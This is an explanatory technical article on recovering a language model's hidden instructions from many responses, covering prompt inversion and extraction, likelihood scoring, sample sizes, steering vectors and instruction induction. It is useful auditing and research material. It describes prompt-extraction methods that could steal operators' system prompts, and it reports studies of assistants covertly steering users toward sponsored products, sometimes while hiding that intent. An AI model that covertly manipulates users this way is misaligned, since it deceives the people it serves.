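# Recovering a language model's implicit instructions from many responses

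## What an implicit instruction is and what can be recovered of it

A large language model's response depends on the visible question, any other text that comes before it, and the model's training. An implicit instruction is a rule or goal that shapes the responses but that the person examining them cannot see. Researchers have several methods for recovering one, using either the responses or the numbers the model computes while producing them. Nearly all of these methods combine many responses, because any single response is consistent with many different instructions.

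For example, the operator of a booking website might give its travel assistant a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before every user's message. One line is an instruction to lean slightly towards the train when a train and a coach are about equally good. Users see only the replies, which is the usual arrangement according to *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024). One user asks how to get from Lyon to Turin, and the assistant recommends a train. Another asks about Porto and Lisbon, and it recommends a coach. Neither reply reveals the rule, but over many replies the rule shows in how often the assistant recommends the train. On 100 such evenly balanced queries, it might recommend the train 50 times without that line and 60 times with it.

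The example is fictional, but researchers have tested similar cases. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a system prompt for a flight-booking assistant that suggested, but did not require, favouring sponsoring airlines. Each query forced a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, with 100 trials per condition. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Because the same suggestion produced such different rates, nobody can infer the instruction from a rate without knowing the model.

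The query matters as much. Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) and found an average rate of 46.9%. The rate fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, even though the hidden suggestion was still in place. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) reports that the system prompt's effect also varies across standard test sets. The choice of system prompt explained 42.9% of the variation in output similarity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that invite different styles of working, but 1.7% on MMLU, whose questions mostly have one canonical answer.

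The nearest case to an effect as slight as the train rule is in *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), where simulated travellers judged the same 143 offers twice, once with a message from a commission-aware travel agent and once with a plain factual description. Acceptance was 7.69 percentage points higher with the agent's message, a net difference of eleven offers. This measures how often simulated travellers accepted offers, not how often an agent recommends something. People who see one conversation are bad at noticing even strong steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose a book with the help of a chatbot instructed to promote certain titles. Only 22.3% reported any bias, and 14.6% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent.

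### Where the instruction comes from

The travel assistant's rule is in a hidden prompt, which is text in the model's input that the observer can't see. Usually this is a system prompt. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) extends the category to instructions that an attacker plants in a document the model retrieves, and to goals that a model picks up from contextual cues, such as a remark that it is being inspected.

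An operator could get the same behaviour without writing any rule. Suppose the hidden text contains twenty past conversations in which a human agent chose the train whenever the options were close. A capable model will tend to continue the pattern. This is called in-context learning, in which a model performs a task it infers from the prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). The past conversations serve as demonstrations, which are input-output pairs that show the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses much simpler demonstrations, such as a list of words each followed by its opposite and then a new word, with no instruction to give antonyms. An observer can state the rule, but there is no original statement to compare it with.

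The preference may also be learned in training and stored in the model's weights. An assistant fine-tuned on thousands of train-friendly transcripts will lean towards trains even with an empty system prompt. The training data need not mention the preference. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a system prompt about loving cats continues sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers can acquire the preference for cats. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the teacher's instruction from the numbers alone. They did five runs for each of four animals, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal.

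A 60% share of trains looks the same whichever of these produced it. The practical difference is where to get a baseline, the responses collected without the instruction for comparison. For a hidden prompt or hidden demonstrations, the baseline comes from the same model with that text removed, but a trained habit requires an earlier version of the model, which the observer may not have.

### How a model produces a response

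A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $\ell_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into next-token probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j / T)}$$

The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature $T$ controls how evenly probability is spread across the tokens.

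Suppose that at the deciding word the assistant gives "train" a probability of 0.6 and "coach" 0.4 at temperature 1. The probability of "train" falls to 0.55 at temperature 2 and rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5. Near temperature 0 the choice is certain, so sending the same query 100 times produces the same reply every time. With sampling switched on, the replies vary, and an observer can estimate the probabilities from their proportions. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) shows that an observer can reconstruct the probabilities with enough queries, and calls text-only output at temperature 0 the only foolproof protection for a prompt. That seems too strong for a rule like the one about trains, since 100 different queries still produce 100 informative replies at any temperature.

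Between the input and the logits lie the layers: 28 of them in GPT-J, an older open model that recurs in this research. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the state at the last token after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that processes each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$, which moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Attention heads are the only way the line about trains can affect how the model processes the word "train" several hundred tokens later, because nothing else in the layer connects positions. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and position. Steering means adding a vector to the activations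 to change the model's behaviour.

### Wording, effect or vector

Exact wording is the hardest thing to recover. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model to reconstruct prompts from responses. It reproduced 21.1% of user prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, and the average similarity in meaning between original and reconstruction was 96.7 out of 100. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, ran the same method on system prompts and got no exact matches, with a similarity of 91.4. These similarity scores, which compare embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text), make the method look somewhat better than it is. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, stopped reporting them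 because nearly everything scores high.

An instruction's exact wording is hard to recover partly because the responses may hardly depend on it. Wu and colleagues reworded their airline suggestion twice while keeping its meaning, and the recommendation rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.90 and p = 0.66). The effects may still differ, but an observer who only counts sponsored flights has little chance of telling the three versions apart.

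For most purposes, it is enough to recover an instruction that has the same effect as the original. A regulator checking whether an assistant favours trains does not need the exact words, although someone trying to prove that a competitor copied a system prompt does. One of the prompts that Hu and colleagues tried to recover began "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Their method returned a description of "a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats". Across the four animals tested, the model named the intended animal in 98% of test answers with the original prompts, 88% with the recovered prompts and 5% with its default prompt.

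However, a text can make the collected responses probable and still be useless as an explanation. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) point out that methods which search for the prompt that best fits a given answer consistently produce unintelligible strings of tokens. They attribute this to the problem being ill-posed, meaning that it has no single well-determined solution. A useful recovered instruction therefore has to be readable and has to produce the behaviour on queries that weren't used to find it.

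The third possible target is a vector, rather than text, that induces the behaviour. Todd and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts and added the result at layer 12 of GPT-J while the model processed a single unseen word. The model then gave the opposite of the word 24.3% of the time, without any demonstrations. A more selective average over a few attention heads, which they named a function vector, works better. For the travel assistant, such a vector could make a model without the hidden line favour trains. Someone would still have to put the vector into words to learn that the hidden line was about trains.

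### What "averaging" means

Descriptions of this work often speak of averaging over responses. The word covers three quite different operations.

Pooling means giving many responses to one reader, human or model, who writes down the instruction that would account for them. The responses are not averaged. Zhang and colleagues had their trained model read up to 64 responses side by side. When they instead averaged the internal encodings of 16 responses, the training error was clearly higher, probably because the mean blurs the details that distinguish one response from another. Averaging text embeddings is still good enough to detect that an operator has changed the hidden prompt, though not to recover what the new one says. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a test for this called Prompt Detective, which collects responses under two system prompts, averages the embeddings of each set,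 and checks whether the two means differ by more than chance would explain.

A second operation averages the log-likelihood of the responses under a candidate prompt. The observer writes down a guess $s$, places it in the system prompt, and computes how probable the model then finds the responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to the queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

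In a simplified example, the travel assistant gives 100 replies, each just a choice between train and coach, and 60 recommend the train. The guess "lean slightly towards the train", which gives trains a probability of 0.6, scores −0.673 per reply. An empty prompt, which gives them 0.5, scores −0.693. This difference is small, but over all 100 replies it makes the observed choices about 7.5 times as probable under the first guess as under the empty prompt. A single train recommendation would favour the first guess by a factor of only 1.2. The guess "always recommend the train" is ruled out as soon as one reply recommends the coach.

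Hu and colleagues prove that, in expectation, no candidate scores higher than the prompt that generated the responses, and that under mild conditions none scores equally high. So in principle the wording can be recovered. But the proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered responses sampled at temperature 1, and nobody can score every possible text.

Averaging activations is the operation behind the antonym vector. For prompts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that share a task, it takes the mean of the vectors at one layer and position:

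$$\bar{h}_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(p_i)$$

Averaging attention-head outputs over many prompts tends to cancel details specific to each prompt, such as those about Lyon or Lisbon, and keeps what the prompts share. They share a format and language as well as the rule, which is a reason to subtract a baseline. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends this averaging to task prompts without demonstrations.

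### A family without a name

This work has no single established name. Ye and colleagues call their problem "language model inversion", Zhang and colleagues also use "prompt extraction", and *DORY* (2024) uses the term "prompt recovery". Gressel and colleagues use "instruction set retrieval" for reading a list of instructions from activations. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) lists "function vectors", "task vectors" and "in-context vectors" as concurrent proposals. Much of the inversion work treats the prompt as a secret that an attacker might steal, and measures how closely the recovered text matches the original. Research on vectors studies how a model represents a task and measures whether the model performs it, so a high score in one line of work is little evidence of success in the other.

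### What each level of access permits

A practitioner's choice among these methods depends mainly on what the model's operator exposes. Token probabilities carry much more information than text does. Using the probabilities from up to 64 generation steps, Nazir and colleagues recovered 51% of user prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. System prompts were much harder to recover. Token F1, which measures token overlap between the original and the reconstruction on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 89 on user prompts to between 34 and 38 on two sets of system prompts. The 51% therefore doesn't indicate how much could be recovered from the travel assistant. Operators can also block this method, and by 2025 some had removed the interface setting it relies on.

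An observer may have the full weights of an open-weight model while the hidden prompt runs on somebody else's server. With these weights, the observer can score candidate prompts against collected replies, or optimise a soft prompt, which is a sequence of freely adjustable input vectors used in place of prompt text. To get the activations that the model computed under the hidden prompt, the observer needs access to the run itself.

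| Access | What the observer gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replies to chosen queries | Counting choices, pooling replies in one reader, testing whether two hidden prompts differ |
| Token probabilities | Also the probabilities of possible next tokens | More exact reconstruction of prompts; scoring candidate instructions, if the observer can set the system prompt and score given replies |
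| Full weights | Also the model's internal computation, on any input the observer can supply | Optimising soft prompts, averaging activations into a vector, steering; reading activations under the hidden instruction, if the observer can record that run |

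## How many responses are needed, and what averaging cannot settle

After the 100 replies in the travel example, an observer who initially thought the two prompts equally likely would favour "lean slightly towards the train" over an empty prompt by 7.5 to 1. Those odds are too weak to support an accusation against an operator. More replies improve the odds, at a rate that depends on how differently the model behaves under the two prompts. Averaged vectors also improve with more responses, but by a different formula. Some errors stay the same size no matter how many responses the observer collects.

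### How evidence accumulates

Suppose the observer is deciding between two candidate instructions, $A$ and $B$. A reply $y$ to the query $x$ multiplies the odds on $A$ by $p(y \mid x, A)/p(y \mid x, B)$. The logarithm of this factor is the log-likelihood ratio, and for independent replies the logarithms add up. If $A$ is the real instruction, the expected contribution of one reply is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

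$$D(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_y p(y \mid x, A)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x, A)}{p(y \mid x, B)}$$

The divergence is zero if $A$ and $B$ give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. (The proof by Hu and colleagues that responses identify their prompt rests on the same quantity.)

When the coach is the somewhat better choice, the assistant might recommend the train in 20% of replies without the hidden line and 30% with it. Each train recommendation then adds log(0.30/0.20), or 0.405 nats, to the log odds that the line is present, and each coach recommendation subtracts 0.134. If the line is present, each reply adds about 0.028 nats on average. An observer who starts from even odds needs log 100, or 4.61 nats, to reach odds of 100 to 1, which takes about 164 replies. If the assistant recommended the train in 90% of replies with the line and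 10% without it, each reply would add 1.76 nats on average, and about three would be enough.

| Train rate with the line | Train rate without it | Nats per reply | Replies for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.005 | 920 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | 229 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.028 | 164 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.041 | 112 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.758 | 3 |

Detecting a five-point gap takes roughly four times as many replies as detecting a ten-point gap. A rise from 1% to 5% is easier to establish than one from 50% to 60%, because seeing a recommendation that hardly ever occurs without the instruction is strong evidence of the instruction.

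These numbers are averages, and results vary widely between observers. After 164 replies in the 30% case, the total evidence has a mean of 4.6 nats and a standard deviation of 3.2. About half of observers would still be short of 100 to 1, and about 7% would have evidence favouring the wrong candidate. An observer would need about 380 replies for a 90% chance of reaching 100 to 1.

The alternative is to check after every reply and stop when one candidate is probable enough. Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, analyse this procedure for identifying which of several known models is behind an interface, and the mathematics also applies to a list of candidate instructions. If the observer stops once one candidate's probability reaches $1-\delta$, the chance of naming the wrong one is at most $\delta$. Under this rule, the average number of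 replies in the 30% case is close to 164.

Das and Gupta also prove an upper limit on the number of replies for $M$ candidates. If every pair of candidates differs by at least $\eta$ on some query, where $\eta$ is the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of each kind of reply, then $M-1$ comparisons between two candidates at a time are enough to find the right one, and each comparison takes $n$ replies, rounded up to a whole number:

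$$n = 8\,\ln\big((M-1)/\delta\big)\,/\,\eta^{2}$$

If one candidate predicts 30% and the other 20%, $\eta$ is 0.2, and at most 922 replies are needed for 99% confidence. With 20 candidates, the limit is 28,690. These limits are pessimistic, partly because the proof uses a knockout tournament that collects fresh replies for every comparison. An observer who can compute likelihoods can score the same replies under every candidate. Suppose a thousand candidates are equally probable at first, and the right one predicts 30% while all the others predict 20%. About 409 replies then give the right one odds of 100 to 1 over all the others combined.

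All this assumes that the real instruction is on the list. Suppose the assistant recommends the train 27% of the time because of a rule that isn't on the list. The observer's 30% candidate is wrong, but it still reaches odds of 100 to 1 over the 20% candidate after about 384 replies, because it is closer to the true rate. High odds therefore show only that one candidate fits the replies better than the others on the list.

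### Error in an averaged vector

For activations, the observer wants the direction in which the instruction shifts the model's internal state. Each response gives a noisy reading of it. Part of the noise comes from the query, since a question about Lyon shifts the activations differently from one about Lisbon, and part comes from the wording that the model happened to sample. With $m$ queries and $k$ responses to each, the expected squared error of the average is

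$$\frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}$$

Here $B$ is the variance between queries and $W$ is the variance between responses to the same query, each summed over the vector's coordinates. Repeating a query reduces only the second term. Miller (2024) derives the same formula for test scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

Suppose the instruction's own effect has a squared length of 1, with $B = 15$ and $W = 10$, and the observer can afford 200 responses. If they come from 20 queries with ten responses each, the squared error is 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80. If they come from 200 different queries, it is 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.125. To turn these errors into a cosine with the true direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), a convenient approximation is

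$$\text{cosine} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \text{squared error}}}$$

This gives about 0.75 for 20 queries and 0.94 for 200. Unlimited repeats of the 20 queries would only raise 0.75 to 0.76. The approximation assumes that the error is perpendicular to the true direction and that its squared length equals the expected value. Both assumptions are reasonable when the noise is spread over thousands of dimensions, but less so when a few dimensions dominate.

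Some experimental evidence supports using such a signal-to-noise ratio. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared length of a difference-in-means vector by the total variance within the two groups. In synthetic data, where they knew the true direction, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the vector's cosine to that direction. The test checks only whether the two quantities rise together, not whether the formula itself is correct.

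Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many questions a steering vector needs to stabilize. For each of 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, he took 500 questions and recorded activations at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat with each of two opposite answers filled in. He averaged the differences between the two activations over random subsets of the questions and compared each result with the average over all 500. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 questions and above 0.95 with 150.

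Those figures slightly overstate how close each subset's average is to the true direction, because each subset is part of the 500 questions it is compared with. The same approximation as before gives a correction. If the noise variance per question is 25 times the squared signal, the expected cosines with the 500-question average are 0.92 at 100 questions and 0.95 at 150, which is close to what Braun found. The expected cosines with the true direction are 0.89 and 0.93. The example above also has a total noise variance of 25, so its numbers are realistic for this kind of data. However, Braun's answers were filled in rather than sampled, so his experiment contains no variance of the $W$ type.

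Convergence was far quicker when Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question and recorded the activations before any answer. Ten pairs were then enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets. By the same calculation, this means the noise variance per pair is at most about 1.1 times the squared signal. The number of samples needed therefore depends heavily on the prompts, and a figure from one set-up may be wrong by a factor of ten or more in another.

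The baseline adds its own error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that if the concept examples are fixed and the observer draws $N$ random reference examples, the total variance of a difference-in-means vector is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$. Here $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of a single reference example, summed over coordinates. Their experiments on images, tables and text, with $N$ from 10 to 300, closely matched this formula.

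The theorem covers only the reference side. When both sides are random samples, their errors add, so even a very large baseline can't make up for a small set of instructed responses. In the example with 200 queries, an independent, equally noisy baseline of 200 responses would double the squared error to 0.25 and lower the cosine from 0.94 to 0.89.

The observer doesn't know $B$, $W$ or the true direction, but can estimate the cosine between the full average and the true direction by splitting the data. The observer divides the queries at random into two halves, averages each half, and computes the cosine $c$ between the two averages. Under the same approximation, the full average has a cosine of $\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}$ with the true direction. In the 20-query example, two halves of ten queries each would have a cosine of about 0.38, which correctly implies 0.75 for the full average. It's important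 to split the queries rather than the responses, because two halves with five responses to every query would share the same query noise. Their averages would have a cosine of 0.95, and the estimate for the full average would be much too high.

### What more responses never fix

The "true direction" in these formulas is the average direction of an unlimited supply of similar responses, which may not be the direction of the instruction's effect. The average also includes the language, topic and format that all the travel replies share. If this shared content is perpendicular to the instruction's effect and five times as long, the average has a cosine of 0.20 with the effect, even with infinitely many responses. Subtracting a baseline with the same shared content solves this because, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes, any constant offset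 cancels in a difference of two means.

Even with a baseline, a stable vector may depend on how the observer collected the data. Braun extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, varying whether each prompt contained an instruction, examples or a filled-in answer. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are almost perpendicular, and more data of the same types would not bring them together. The vectors steered the model about equally well on average, so the low cosines don't show that one of them is wrong. Convergence is therefore little evidence that a vector is the only representation of a behaviour.

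More replies also cannot distinguish two instructions that predict the same replies to every query the observer asked. Suppose the train arrives first on all the routes in the sample. "Lean towards the train" and "lean towards the earlier arrival" then give identical predictions, so every reply has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, and even a million replies leave the odds unchanged. The observer can distinguish the two by asking about routes where the coach arrives first and the options are otherwise equal. On those routes, the train might get 60% of recommendations under the first rule and 40% under the second, and about 57 replies would then be enough for odds of 100 to 1.

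Finally, the responses may come from a mixture of behaviours. Suppose a hidden rule is to recommend the train to business travellers and the coach to students, and the model complies 90% of the time in each case. If half the queries come from each group, the train gets 50% of the recommendations, as it would on balanced queries with no rule. The overall count therefore hides the rule, although about 13 replies to business travellers alone would favour it over no rule by 100 to 1. The same problem arises when an operator tests two prompts on different users. If one prompt leads the model to recommend the train 60% of the time and the other 50%, the pooled rate over equal numbers of responses is 55%, and the instruction that best fits that rate matches neither prompt.

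The same happens with vectors. Two opposite effects of equal size average to zero. Two perpendicular effects of equal size average to a vector that has a cosine of 0.71 with each and may not correspond to anything the model does. The observer can check for this by comparing each individual difference with the mean. Braun found that steering worked best on datasets where the differences pointed the same way as the mean, and worse where they were scattered or contradictory. A low average cosine between the two doesn't prove a mixture, because it could also be ordinary noise, but it is a reason to sort the responses by type of query and average each group separately.

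### Choosing queries

For a fixed number of responses, the error formula always gives a smaller error for new queries than for repeats. The term $W/(mk)$ depends only on the total number of responses, while $B/m$ shrinks with every new query. In Miller's example, the difficulty of test questions varies evenly from impossible to trivial. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. Repeats make sense when new queries are hard to find, or when the observer wants to know the rate on one particular query.

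Paraphrases and translations don't count as new queries. Many questions in a reading test called DROP share a passage, and when Miller adjusted for this, the standard error tripled. Two hundred questions about the same 20 routes are likely closer to 20 independent queries than to 200.

The queries also have to separate the candidates. Das and Gupta show that a set of tests guarantees a minimum separation only if every pair of candidates differs by at least that much on some test. Finding such a set with the lowest total weight is a standard computer science problem called weighted set cover. With a short list of candidates, the observer can check for separation by hand, using a table of the responses expected under each instruction for each type of query and looking for identical rows. Das and Gupta suggest choosing the next query by the largest expected information gain given the current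 probabilities, a rule they don't claim is optimal. Their analysis also assumes that every test starts in a fresh context, so each query should go into a new conversation.

This approach can only separate candidates the observer has already thought of, so some of the budget should go to varied queries that no candidate suggested.

### Choosing the temperature

Temperature affects how many replies the observer needs. Suppose the assistant's choice comes down to one token. On evenly balanced queries, the line raises the train rate from 50% to 60% at temperature 1, and the observer needs 229 replies. At temperature 0.5, the line raises the rate from 50% to 69%, and 61 replies are enough. At 0.1, eight are enough. On the queries where the rates were 20% and 30% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the number needed from 164 to 78. But at 0.1 the assistant almost always recommends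 the coach, with or without the line, so the number rises to about 5,000.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for small changes in a model's weights. As the temperature approaches zero, a query with one clear top token becomes useless for detecting a change, while a query with two or more tied top tokens becomes extremely sensitive. To find near-ties, they send many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one output. Fewer than 1,500 requests were enough on most of the commercial services they tested. The method can reveal that a model or its hidden prompt has changed, but it can't identify the new instruction.

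Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise when the goal is to measure a rate. In his true-or-false example, the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1, which removes the noise within questions but triples the variance between them. In another example, lowering the temperature changes the average score from 67% to 75%.

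A low temperature with nearly tied queries is a good way to find out whether a hidden instruction has any effect, but to measure the size of the effect on users, the observer should keep the temperature that the users get. To score candidate instructions, the observer also needs to compute the probabilities at the temperature that produced the replies, or the likelihood ratios will be wrong.

### Choosing the baseline

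The best baseline uses the same queries and the same hidden text, but without the line being tested. An empty system prompt would also remove the assistant's name, tone and formatting rules, so the difference between the two sets of responses would include their effects.

Using the same queries on both sides also reduces noise, because a query that favours the train does so with and without the line. If the two sides have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the gap needed to show that one model is better than another on a coding test with 164 questions. It is about 11 percentage points in an unpaired comparison, about 8 in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 in a paired one with repeated answers. Across many tests, Wang found that after pairing, most of the remaining noise usually came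 from sampling the answers. Repeats are therefore more useful in a paired comparison than in an unpaired one, although new queries still reduce both this noise and the noise from the choice of queries.

A matched baseline is often unavailable, for instance when the instruction comes from training and the earlier model can't be accessed. One common substitute, described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is the average over the whole dataset, including the examples that show the behaviour. If a fraction $f$ of the dataset shows the behaviour, subtracting this average gives a vector with the same direction as subtracting the average of the remaining examples, but $1-f$ times the length, so the substitute works almost as well unless $f$ is large. Another option is mean-centring, which the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language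 Models* (2025) defines as subtracting the average activation of a training dataset from that of the target dataset. If the training dataset is general text, however, the vector for the travel assistant would represent travel as well as trains.

The observer can test for this kind of contamination. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) plants an irrelevant topic in the data and measures the cosine between the steering vector and the direction of that topic. In the travel case, the observer could put more questions about Italy on the instructed side and measure the cosine between the resulting vector and the Italy direction.

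However, removing everything that several behaviours share can also remove part of what produces them. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examines vectors for four emotions in a speech model. Three of the vectors had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with a single shared direction. Steering towards anger gave anger a probability of 0.184 and happiness 0.334. Subtracting half of the shared component raised anger to 0.288 and lowered happiness to 0.162. But subtracting all of it reduced anger to 0.016, below the rate without steering, so the shared component evidently helped make the speech sound angry.

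## Inferring the instruction from the text of many responses

The simplest way to recover an instruction from a set of responses is to show them to a capable language model and ask what instruction would produce them. The alternative is to train an inverter, a model that reconstructs prompts from responses, using responses whose prompts are known. Both approaches recover an instruction's general meaning much more often than its wording.

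### Asking a model for the instruction

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) introduced the simple procedure in *Instruction Induction*. They showed a model five input-output pairs, told it that a friend had written the outputs by following an instruction, and let it complete the sentence "The instruction was". For pairs such as "Sorry I messed up" and "I apologise for my wrongdoings", a good instruction would be to translate the inputs into more formal language. They tested the procedure on 24 tasks, from writing a word's plural to rating how similar two sentences are.

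The same instruction can have many wordings, so they scored each one by whether it works. Their measure, execution accuracy, gives a model the proposed instruction $I$ and a new input $x_n$, without any demonstrations, and compares its answer $I(x_n)$ with the correct output $y_n$. The result is the average over $N$ inputs that played no part in finding the instruction:

$$\text{execution accuracy}(I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{score}\big(I(x_n),\, y_n\big)$$

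With 100 inputs per task, instructions from InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6 on average, which is 65.7% of the 66.4 scored by instructions people wrote. The original GPT-3, which was the same size but had no such training, reached 9.8% of the human score. It often wrote only a phrase such as "The friend's output was:". The human score is well below 100 partly because InstructGPT also carried out the instructions and sometimes failed at correct ones.

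InstructGPT's mistakes were often close to the correct instruction. For plurals it proposed "Add 's' to the end of each word", which works for "cat" but not for "child". For opposites it proposed "Reverse the input", which could also mean spelling the word backwards. Some examples fit more than one rule. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the rule could be to pick words with three letters or words containing a T. Five examples were usually enough to resolve this ambiguity in these 24 tasks.

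The 24 tasks are still used to test small models, as in *GFlowPO* (2026), which uses models with 7 billion parameters. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 18 models, none newer than early 2025, on harder tasks. In one comparison, each model wrote an instruction from three example questions without answers. When o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, used its instruction instead of a short description of the task, its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.7% on one set of tasks and fell from 85.0% to 81.9% on another. A strong model can often work out what to do from the short description alone, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether a longer instruction is right. Execution accuracy is informative only where the model would behave differently without the instruction.

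Unfamiliar rules are harder to infer than to follow. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which changes the rules of arithmetic, most models did better when given the rule without examples than when given 512 examples without the rule. The models didn't treat the examples as noise, so the difficulty was in working out the rule. Choosing informative inputs helps. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a method that does this identified hidden programs with up to 22 percentage points higher accuracy than a language model alone, using up to 10.5 fewer examples.

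A model reading responses may also describe their most obvious feature and miss the hidden one. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini number sequences from the animal-loving teachers, it never named the right animal in 20 runs, even though it had the scores of its earlier guesses. One of its guesses for the cat data was "a strict numeric puzzle solver".

The travel assistant presents a similar problem. If a model is given 100 replies and 60 recommend the train, nothing in them shows that the normal number is 50, so the model would probably just describe a polite travel assistant. The observer should therefore include baseline replies to the same queries. For a difference this small, it is also safer to count the recommendations first and give the model the totals.

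### Training an inverter on many responses

Zhang and colleagues call their trained inverter output2prompt. It is based on T5, a small language model with two parts: an encoder that turns text into vectors and a decoder that writes text from them. To recover a hidden user prompt, it works as follows:

1. The observer collects 64 responses to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5, so that the responses would differ, and at most 64 tokens of each.
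2. The encoder processes each response separately and produces one vector per token.
3. The software joins these vectors end to end, giving up to 4,096 of them.
4. The decoder writes the prompt one token at a time, using all the vectors at every step.

Training the inverter on the responses to 30,000 known prompts adjusts its weights to make the original prompts more probable. This took four hours on one graphics processor.

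Encoding the responses separately takes much less computation than encoding them together, because an encoder compares every token in its input with every other token. Encoding $n$ responses of $l$ tokens as one text takes $(nl)^2 = n^2l^2$ comparisons. Encoding them separately takes $l^2$ for each response, or $nl^2$ in total. For 64 responses of 64 tokens, this reduces the number of comparisons from 16.8 million to 262,144.

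In a test with 16 responses, separate encoding cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes and made training about four times as fast. The saving was less than sixteenfold because the comparisons are only part of the work. The training error was nearly the same, which makes sense because the responses are independent samples and the decoder can still combine information from all of them.

System prompts require a different set of responses, since the hidden text stays the same while the visible query changes. Zhang and colleagues used four queries, each asking the assistant for 16 short items, such as sentences describing itself or questions a user could ask it. They trained this version on 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real custom chatbots. These queries reveal an assistant's role, but a slight preference for trains might not affect any of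 the 64 items. An observer would probably have to train an inverter on replies to evenly balanced travel queries to detect that preference.

The benefit of more responses diminishes quickly. On user prompts to Llama 2 Chat, two responses gave a cosine similarity above 93.5, and 64 gave 96.7. BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences, was above 53.4 with 32 responses and 56.8 with 64.

An inverter trained on one model also works on others, but with a clear loss of wording. These are the results for the inverter trained on Llama 2 Chat:

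| Model that wrote the responses | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (7B) | 96.7 | 56.8 | 21.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.0 | 33.4 | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 93.4 | 32.4 | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 92.4 | 31.0 | 6.1% |

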